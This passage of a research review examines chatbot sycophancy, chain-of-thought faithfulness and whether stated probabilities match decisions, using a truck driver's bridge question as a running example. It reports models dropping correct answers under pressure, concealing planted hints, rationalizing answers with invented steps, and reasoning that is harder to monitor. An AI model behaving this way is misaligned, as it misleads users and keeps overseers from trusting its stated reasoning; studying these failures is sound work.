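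They counted two outcomes as backing down, and didn't report how common each was. In some conversations the model endorsed the false claim, for example by writing that the Earth is flat, and in others it only suspended judgment. Endorsing the claim was clearly unjustified, because a skeptical argument that applies equally to every claim gives no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one. Suspending judgment is a familiar, if extreme, response to skepticism.

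Sokol and colleagues observe that the models held their position while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they had none left. On Brandom's account, a speaker who cannot meet a challenge should withdraw her claim, so the models acted well if the challenge deserved an answer. But a person can reasonably say, "I can't refute your argument, but I'm more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than I am in any of its premises." According to the researchers, no model gave this kind of reply at the point where it backed down.

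The study didn't include the same conversations with people, so we don't know how many would have taken it. It also didn't compare the five claims with trivial ones. A model might defend arithmetic much longer than the date of Mill Bridge and still fail this test. The results are evidence that these beliefs could be changed, but they don't show whether some beliefs are more central to a model than others.

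### Writing down the evidence before reading the objection

A complaint may influence a model's assessment of its own work if the model reads the complaint first. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested a way to prevent this. Before it sees the user's reply, the model privately lists its main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it is. When a complaint is vague, it then keeps well-supported claims and asks the user what went wrong, and it checks any specific fault the user names.

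Bui, who works at Google, tested five Gemini models. In one experiment, the models had to respond to criticism of finished reports and calculations. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Method | Good work spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Faulty work fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
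| Record written before reading it | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Most of the benefit came from writing the record before the complaint. A record written afterward helped only a little, even though the model used the same form and followed the same rules. In code reviews, a vague complaint lowered the models' confidence about equally whether the code was right or wrong. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments without a record, and 0.02% with one written before the complaint.

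Simply telling a model to stand firm worked less well than the record. On difficult exam questions where half of the user's hints were valid, stronger instructions to resist made the models reject more mistaken hints but also more valid ones. The record gave the best balance, or tied for it, on all four models compared, and raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gains may be smaller elsewhere. The mistaken complaints in this test were usually vague, which favored a rule that treats vague complaints with suspicion. Real users can make vague complaints that are right or specific ones that are wrong. A record can also make a model more likely to keep a bad guess. In a test on financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and keeping it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had little to gain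 on the reports. It spoiled none of its 15 good reports without a record and one with a record.

The driver can try something similar. Before she mentions her doubt, she can ask the chatbot what its date for Mill Bridge is based on and how sure it is. If it names a county document, she can compare that document with the register. If it has no source, the register is a good reason for it to change its answer, but her doubt alone is still not a good reason.

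## Testing whether the written reasoning determines the answer

Having a model list its evidence before it reads a complaint, as Bui did, helps only if changing that evidence would change the answer. If the chatbot would have told the driver to expect a weight limit whatever date it had written for Mill Bridge, proving the date wrong won't change its advice.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each written step should affect the answer. The answer should depend only on the written steps. The reasoning should mention every important influence on the answer. It should also follow proper standards, such as valid logic, though Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly. No single test covers all four. For example, deleting a step shows whether that step affected the answer, but not whether the model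 left out another influence.

### Editing the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small open models four kinds of two-choice questions, such as whether a statement contains an anachronism. For questions the models had answered correctly, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although writing out reasoning had hardly improved average accuracy on that task.

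So a model may not need its written reasoning to reach an answer, yet still change the answer when the reasoning changes. This matters for whether a model is committed to its reasons, because a reason can constrain an answer it did not originally produce.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, edited more finely. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also presented each sentence alone and checked whether it was enough to recover the answer. These are the results for four of their 16 models, on judging whether a review is positive or negative and on school math problems:

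| Model | Reviews: removal changed the answer | Reviews: one sentence was enough | Math: removal changed the answer | Math: one sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and that of GPT-5.4 and Claude decorative. But the o4-mini figures for reviews are suspicious. With only two possible answers, guessing would recover the original one about half the time, yet o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time. It probably often failed to give a usable answer when given only a fragment of reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, because edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, and a changed answer can then reflect confusion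 rather than the importance of the missing step.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. If three sentences each give a good reason to call a review negative, removing one shouldn't change the verdict, but the sentence-removal test would then count the reasoning as decorative. In Park and colleagues' retraction test, by contrast, keeping the answer was correct when a model lost one of two independent reasons. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a sentence changed 35% of Claude's answers, compared with 3% when there was only one cue.

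### Planting a hint

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention that. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and invented the intermediate value it needed.

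In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the 2025 design with 12 open reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across the models, 53.9% of hints that came from a user's opinion were acknowledged, compared with 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, so someone who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

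Failing to mention a hint is not always unfaithful, because a correct hint may lead the model to a good derivation that doesn't depend on the hint. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they still follow some. The GPT-5.6 models follow them fairly often and seldom mention them. However, Anthropic and OpenAI now show only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so the reasoning may mention a hint that the summary omits. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

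### Asking mirrored questions

A driver can do a simpler test without planting anything. She asks in one conversation whether Mill Bridge is longer than Ford Bridge, and in another whether Ford Bridge is longer than Mill Bridge. Unless the bridges are equally long, exactly one answer should be yes. If the chatbot answers no both times and gives a different argument each time, it probably fitted the arguments to an answer it already had.

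*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this pattern in leading models of the time, which sometimes switched arguments to justify "no" to both questions. A model might also answer "no" twice because it recalled different lengths on different runs. The researchers acknowledge this but think several lines of evidence suggest rationalization. Asking each question many times helps distinguish these explanations, because faulty recall should produce two yeses about as often as two noes, while a bias toward "no" should produce two noes more often.

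### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity as a list of numbers at the end of the prompt, then averaged it separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and no (μ_no). The difference between these averages gives a direction:

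*w* = μ_yes − μ_no

If the activity for a new question points in this direction, the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 50%. It scored at least 98% for anachronisms and for judging social behavior, and 81% to 96% for sports. It scored only 69% to 88% for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

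To see whether this direction affects the answer, they steered the models by adding α*w*, a multiple of *w*, to the models' activity *x* during writing. This changed answers more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model, steered toward calling a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

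The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have partly influenced the last word directly rather than through the reasoning. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that steering reasoning models changed between 7% and 79% of their decisions about whether to use a tool, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning often rationalized the new decision instead of resisting it.

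*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points during their reasoning, it compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with that of a separate model that could read only the text so far. On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe was accurate long before the answer could be predicted from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both predictors started near chance and improved gradually.

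They call the first pattern performative, because the model goes on reasoning as if it were undecided. Stopping the models once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore unnecessary, but that doesn't make it fake, since people also check answers they are already fairly sure of. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking, appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflected real uncertainty.

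A probe may also pick up the word a model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. Another probe, applied to the same internal activity, identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, about as often as guessing would. But when they turned on Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning and gave it exam questions, the eventual answer was much easier to identify than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they couldn't tell which change reversed the result.

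The position of the probe therefore matters. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could barely detect a model's decision during the first three quarters of its reasoning but scored almost 98% at the end, when the model may have been about to write the decision. The early probes of Cox and colleagues are less open to this objection, because at that point the model is about to start its reasoning, not give its answer.

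### Removing what the two routes share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared how five small open models answer with and without reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, software that separates a model's activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed these shared features from the direct route and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

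Δ*p* = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

Removing the shared features often lowered the probability a lot, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. However, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54% had an above-average drop, compared with 50% expected by chance. So similar activity in the two routes is not enough to show that the shared concepts matter to the answer.

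The test is less informative about whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes every case where reasoning changed the answer. They also compared activity at the point where the model gives its answer, so some of the shared features may just represent that answer. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability regardless of what the reasoning had contributed.

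### When the reasoning holds but the answer gives way

Most tests of whether models yield to pushback score only the final answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, also checked which answer the reasoning had reached. They used 700 questions from each of three datasets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and GSM8K (school math). After the model's first answer, a simulated user challenged it in eight further rounds. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to emotion, consensus or experts, and suggestions of wrong answers, but no new evidence. A judge model then identified the reasoning's conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer.

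In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C when asked where tonsillar tissue is found. The user then wrote "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded "The answer is C," but it gave D in its reply.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The last column covers the first time the model gave up a right answer in each conversation.

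| Dataset | Reasoning | Right answers given up | Number of first reversals | Reasoning still right at first reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 25 | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch, but multiplying the percentages for MT-Consistency suggests a smaller effect. Qwen gave up a right answer that its own reasoning still supported on about 6% of the questions with reasoning on and about 4% with it off. Reasoning cut the other reversals, in which Qwen's reasoning no longer reached the right answer, from about 26% of the questions to 6%. So the mismatch makes up a larger share of the reversals mainly because reasoning prevented most of the others. It may also have been found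 less often with reasoning off because the judge presumably had only the reply to read, and an explanation in a reply usually agrees with the answer beside it.

The mismatch was less common in math, probably because the last step of a calculation is the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning separately, still reasoned correctly in 9 of its 17 first reversals on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which had its built-in reasoning off and wrote its steps in the reply, did so in only 2 of 9. Those samples are too small to establish a difference. The judging looks fairly sound, since GPT-4o found the same answer in 86 of 100 mismatched pieces of reasoning, a different one in 1, and did not pick an answer in the other 13.

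Li and colleagues then looked at the probabilities Qwen gave to the possible answer letters immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most likely one, and its average probability was 82%. The model apparently still had the correct answer when it finished reasoning and made the error while writing the reply.

Some of these cases may be unlucky samples. If the right letter has a probability of 82%, the software will still pick another one 18% of the time, and the researchers looked only at wrong answers. But the mismatches were most common in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong option, which chance would not explain. Li and colleagues think the user's suggestion competes with the model's own conclusion as it writes the reply.

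When the model's reply disagreed with its reasoning, having it answer again based on that reasoning did more harm than good. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and changed 35% from right to wrong. Li and colleagues explain that reasoning written under pressure includes both the right option and the user's, so the new answer can select the wrong one.

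There may also be a simpler cause. The software doesn't have the right answer and can detect only that the reasoning and the reply disagree, so it will also override right answers that follow faulty reasoning. A driver who notices such a disagreement can't assume that the reasoning is right. She would do better to ask again in a new conversation, without the challenges.

### Hard problems and early answers

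These results don't show that written reasoning is usually for display. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it writes the next word. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing down intermediate results lets a model use them in later steps, so it can solve problems that would otherwise need more layers. The paper also reports that reasoning improves accuracy mainly in math and symbolic logic, and much less on questions of knowledge. The chatbot probably needs its written steps to find the driver the shortest legal route across 40 bridges, but not to tell her the capital of France.

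Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also note that some models solve more problems when they write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Improved accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model used the content of its reasoning. A tester also has to change that content and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

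A model that settles on an answer early may still hold it for good reasons. Cox and colleagues point out that a confident model gains little by working everything out again, and that if it makes a mistake partway through, it may do better to return to its first answer. An experienced engineer may see at a glance that a truck is too heavy for a bridge and do the calculation afterward. The calculation still supports her judgment if a different result would make her reconsider. Likewise, the 1931 date supports the chatbot's advice if a different date would make the chatbot reconsider, even if it settled on the advice before writing the date down.

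Barez and colleagues defend holding models to the standard of faithfulness, even though people also give reasons that don't reflect how they reached a decision. They argue that training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its reasoning, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways they may not inspect a person's thoughts. They also argue that in critical fields people's accounts can be checked against documents, while users often accept a model's reasoning unchecked. That last point is a criticism of users more than of models, since users can check a model's claims against documents too.

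## Testing whether stated beliefs match decisions

Even when a model's written reasons determine its answer, the model may not act on that answer. The chatbot could tell the driver that Mill Bridge probably has a weight limit, then send her fully loaded truck across it.

A decision is a stricter test than a statement because it has to combine how likely something is with what is at stake. Suppose a truck driver asks a chatbot whether to cross a bridge that may have a weight limit. The answer "There may well be a limit" is compatible with almost any later recommendation. But if a detour costs $20 and breaking a limit brings a $200 fine, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of a limit is above 10%. A chatbot that puts the chance at 80% and recommends crossing has made a mistake somewhere. One that puts it at 15% and recommends the detour has not, although it thinks the bridge probably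 has no limit.

We can infer a belief from a decision only if we know how good or bad each outcome would be, so a fair test has to specify this or allow for any reasonable preference. In most of these tests, the decision is also just text. For example, the model writes that it would accept a bet, but no money changes hands. The tests therefore compare the probability a model states with its written answer to a question that requires using that probability.

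### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain that it relies on treating a credence as a fair price. If a contract pays $100 when a statement is true, someone with 60% credence in the statement should be willing to buy the contract for up to $60 or sell it for $60 or more.

Suppose the chatbot is 60% confident that Mill Bridge has a weight limit and 50% confident that it has none. The driver sells it a contract on each statement, the first for $60 and the second for $50.

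| | The bridge has a limit | The bridge has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pays for both contracts | $110 | $110 |
| Chatbot receives | $100 | $100 |
| Chatbot's result | −$10 | −$10 |

If its credences added up to 90%, she could buy both contracts from it for $90 and collect $100. It avoids a sure loss only if its credences add up to exactly 100%. Filbry and colleagues note that, in general, a Dutch book is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break a basic axiom of probability. Early chatbots often broke these axioms. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports systematic deviations from them that resembled people's.

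The loss is guaranteed only if the chatbot accepts both bets. A cautious bettor might notice the trap and refuse the second one, so the argument assumes the link between credence and action that we want to test. Coherent credences don't establish that link either. A chatbot could state credences of 60% and 40%, which no one can exploit, and then ignore both when planning routes.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

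Smolin and Wilder tested the link between stated beliefs and decisions by checking whether a single degree of belief could predict many different answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, where the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf, or whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

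Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice of range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve attached terms to the decision, using four levels of risk and three ways of describing each. At one level, the three prompts were:

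- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- A bet gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These should all lead to the same choice. If a bet gains *r* points when won and loses one point otherwise, its expected gain at a credence of *z* is *rz* − (1 − *z*). This is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20% for *r* = 4.

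Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that the probability *P* of a "yes" to decision *j* depends on it as follows:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* > 0

The ratio −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ* determines the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β*ⱼ* determines how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose that point is 20%. If β*ⱼ* is 2, the model says yes about 75% of the time when its belief is 30%, and about 17% of the time when its belief is 10%. If β*ⱼ* is 10, those figures become more than 99% and almost zero.

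They estimated α and β for each prompt from about 80% of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

The model's restrictions make its success informative. Without them, *z* could store all 16 answers in its decimal places. With them, a higher *z* must make every "yes" more likely, and nothing except *z* may connect one answer with another. When Smolin and Wilder relaxed the model by allowing more flexible curves or a second hidden number, its predictions hardly improved.

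The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the method ranked a pair of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. It did much worse on weaker models, whose decisions still tended to rise with *z*, but only loosely.

In a harder version of the test, the researchers estimated the formula without one way of describing the decisions, one of the three domains, or both, then used it to predict the decisions they had left out. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got significantly worse for weaker ones. A strong model's decisions about patients and survey experiments alone could therefore be used to predict much of its behavior in Werewolf.

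For the best models, asking once for a probability also gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is useful to the driver, who is more likely to ask one question than sixteen.

### Consistent beliefs on a distorted scale

Smolin and Wilder also compared the belief at which each model switched from no to yes with the threshold in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. The weaker models Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched at different beliefs depending on how the decision was described. Models often accepted a bet only at a higher belief than they required for the equivalent decision described as a threshold.

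A model can order cases consistently without using probabilities as instructed. For example, a model that gives a probability of 60% but declines a bet at two to one may still accept such bets more often when it gives 80%. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. They add that reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion, which isn't a fault.

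Much of the agreement between stated beliefs and decisions could, in principle, arise because the model interprets the same facts the same way each time, even if it holds no opinion about the patient between prompts. Every prompt included all the facts of the case and asked the model to reason before answering. The results are hard to explain by surface coherence alone, because the answers came from separate prompts with different wording. But they don't distinguish a stable commitment from reliably inferring the same answer from the context.

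As we saw earlier, a model's probability estimate depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write first, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from inference. A second stage of that experiment, with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, examined how this reasoning affects decisions. Each model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without giving a number, and then answered all 16 prompts after each piece.

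Stated probabilities usually predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same piece of reasoning. For example, if the chatbot's reasoning leads it to expect a weight limit, its stated belief predicts the route it will recommend in that conversation better than the route it will recommend in a later one.

### Models that bet against themselves

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues had reached a much less favorable conclusion a year earlier in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probabilities of events in 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet.

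For a bettor who wants to maximize the logarithm of her wealth, the best stake on "yes" is a fraction of her money given by

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

where *p* is her own probability and *m* is the market's. With *p* at 60%, *m* at 45% and $100 to spend, she should put about $27 on "yes". If *p* is below *m*, she should bet on "no".

Each model chose the side favored by its own stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most cases. Most models' bets were also further from the best stake, on average, than a bet of zero. As a control, the researchers had the models bet on a fair coin at unfair odds. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this perfectly, which shows that they could do the calculation.

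Seeing the market price can explain why a model bet less than its stated belief implied, but it doesn't easily explain why a model bet the other way. The models stated their beliefs before they saw the price and bet afterwards, and the price was evidence, since at least 100 people had made forecasts on each question. A model that moves from 60% toward a market price of 45% should bet less on "yes", but it should switch to "no" only if its estimate falls below 45%.

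Random variation explains more of the mismatch between stated beliefs and bets, because the two came from separate answers. Suppose a model's estimates average 50% but vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the market price is 45%. Any one estimate has about a 31% chance of falling below the price, so two separate estimates fall on opposite sides of it about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). One of the two ways of measuring belief also required the model to answer with a single letter, whereas it could reason before betting.

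But variation of this kind cannot cause a mismatch more than half the time, so something else must have affected the GPT models. One possibility is that the betting prompt influenced them, because its only worked example was a bet on "yes", while the coin prompt had an example for each side. A model that was influenced by the example would bet on "yes" too often, and its bets would be stable but wrong. The bets were stable, with a correlation of about 85% to 90% between two versions of the task that gave the models different goals.

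The way researchers measure belief can also reverse a result. Pal and colleagues tested whether models defended their answers more often when they were more confident in them, and scored this relationship from −1 to 1. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured confidence by token probabilities and 0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated the same answer in 100 attempts.

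### Decisions that contain more than the stated number

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate context, the model diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The researchers used no bets and assumed nothing about the model's preferences.

The first test is whether the model's decision carries any information about the patient beyond its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 20 of them, and well over 30% of those 20 have it. Its decisions must have used information that the stated probability left out. The second test is whether, as its stated probability rises, the model shifts toward decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

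All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first test. The table shows the size of each failure, measured by how much the error in predicting the patient's true condition fell when the prediction used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The values are percentage reductions, where zero is ideal and small negative values are noise.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying infant | Infant fever | Diabetes |
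|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

On the second test, nine combinations clearly shifted in the right direction, six had results compatible with a shift in that direction, and only Llama on infant fever clearly shifted in the wrong direction.

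Yamin and colleagues conclude that the probabilities models report are imperfect summaries of their beliefs, but that the strongest models come close. Noise may explain part of the remaining gap. If a model's reported probability and its decision are separate noisy readings of the same belief, each will contain some information that the other lacks, just as two thermometers together are more accurate than one. A model with a single belief could therefore fail the first test. Smolin and Wilder, one of whom also worked on this study, ran a related check using the belief inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, they estimated the leftover information at less than 5% in relative terms.

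Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes what it says. A system that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first test. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated system could deliberately misreport its beliefs without being caught.

They also checked whether the probabilities agreed with each other. For example, the chance that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the chance if he smokes and the chance if he doesn't, weighted by how likely he is to smoke. Models typically broke this kind of rule by much more than a simple statistical baseline did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated beliefs did not reliably follow such rules more closely. A model may therefore act on its stated beliefs even if they are inconsistent enough to expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

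### Playing against an opponent

In games, a model must also work out which action its belief supports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play a repeated game in which both players choose A or B and a table sets the points for each pair of choices. The opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities, which a model could estimate from earlier rounds.

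The researchers compared each model's play with the best reply to its own estimate of the opponent, taken either from its stated answer or from its internal activity. The best reply to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. That figure includes tiny gains, such as those available when a model gives the worse action a probability of 1%. More informatively, Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The best replies to its stated estimates would also have earned more than it did.

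Part of the cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favored the letter A. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably earn more points.

The models had to reply with one letter and no reasoning, and newer ones did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best action given its stated estimate would have earned more than the one it chose in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before replying, mostly showed no bias toward a particular letter.

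### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Most recent models in the main comparison | What had to match | Reasoning before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The stated belief and the side of a bet | Allowed |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 | The stated belief and all the information in the decision | Depended on the model |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss | The estimate and the highest-scoring action | None |
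| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | The ordering of cases across 16 answers | Requested |

Stronger models account for some of the difference. The best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder's study, where strong and weak models answered the same prompts and the strong ones were much more predictable. The most direct check would be to repeat Pal and colleagues' bets with models as recent as GPT-5.6, but nobody seems to have done this.

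A single model's results also vary with the task. Adding one action more than tripled GPT-5.4 mini's rate of missed gains, and DeepSeek R1 had almost no leftover information on diabetes but more than Llama on heart disease.

The two methods also measure different things. A chatbot might act as if every event were half as likely as it states. Smolin and Wilder's method would still predict its decisions well, because they would rise and fall with the stated probability. But if the chatbot gave an event a 60% chance and the market price implied 45%, it would bet as if the probability were 30%, and Pal and colleagues would record a bet against its stated belief. Both results would be correct, because the chatbot's stated beliefs would reliably show which bridges it treats as riskier but would be a poor guide to whether it would send a truck across a particular one.

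### Updating by Bayes' theorem

The driver may also want to know whether the chatbot changes its credence by the right amount when she gives it evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) · P(not *H*)]

Suppose the chatbot's credence that Mill Bridge has a weight limit (*H*) is 30%. The driver reports cracks in the deck (*E*), and the chatbot thinks that 60% of bridges with a limit have such cracks, compared with 10% of those without. Its new credence should be

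0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The same update is easier to see in odds. The cracks are six times as likely if there is a limit, so the odds go from 3:7 to 18:7. If the chatbot moves only to 55%, it has multiplied its odds by less than three, which is the right direction but not far enough.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares how much models changed the log odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence with how much their own probabilities implied they should. In one example, the hypotheses were that a reader's favorite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was that she likes social observers. The correlation between the actual and implied changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 15 billion weights. But correlation doesn't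 measure whether the changes were large enough, and every model's were too small. Even that Qwen model's changes were on average about half as large as they should have been.

These models were only pre-trained. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, they have no beliefs, and the result shows that larger models predict text more coherently.

Pal and colleagues used medical records to run a similar test on chatbots. Each model gave a probability of diabetes after seeing some of a patient's measurements, and another after seeing the rest. The second probability typically differed by 24 to 50 percentage points from the one Bayes' theorem required, depending on the model. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information.

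That is a striking failure, but the models answered with a single letter and could not reason first. They also had to estimate how likely a particular combination of measurements, such as blood pressure and insulin level, would be in a patient with diabetes. Few doctors could give a sensible number for that, so some of the gap may come from bad estimates rather than bad updating.

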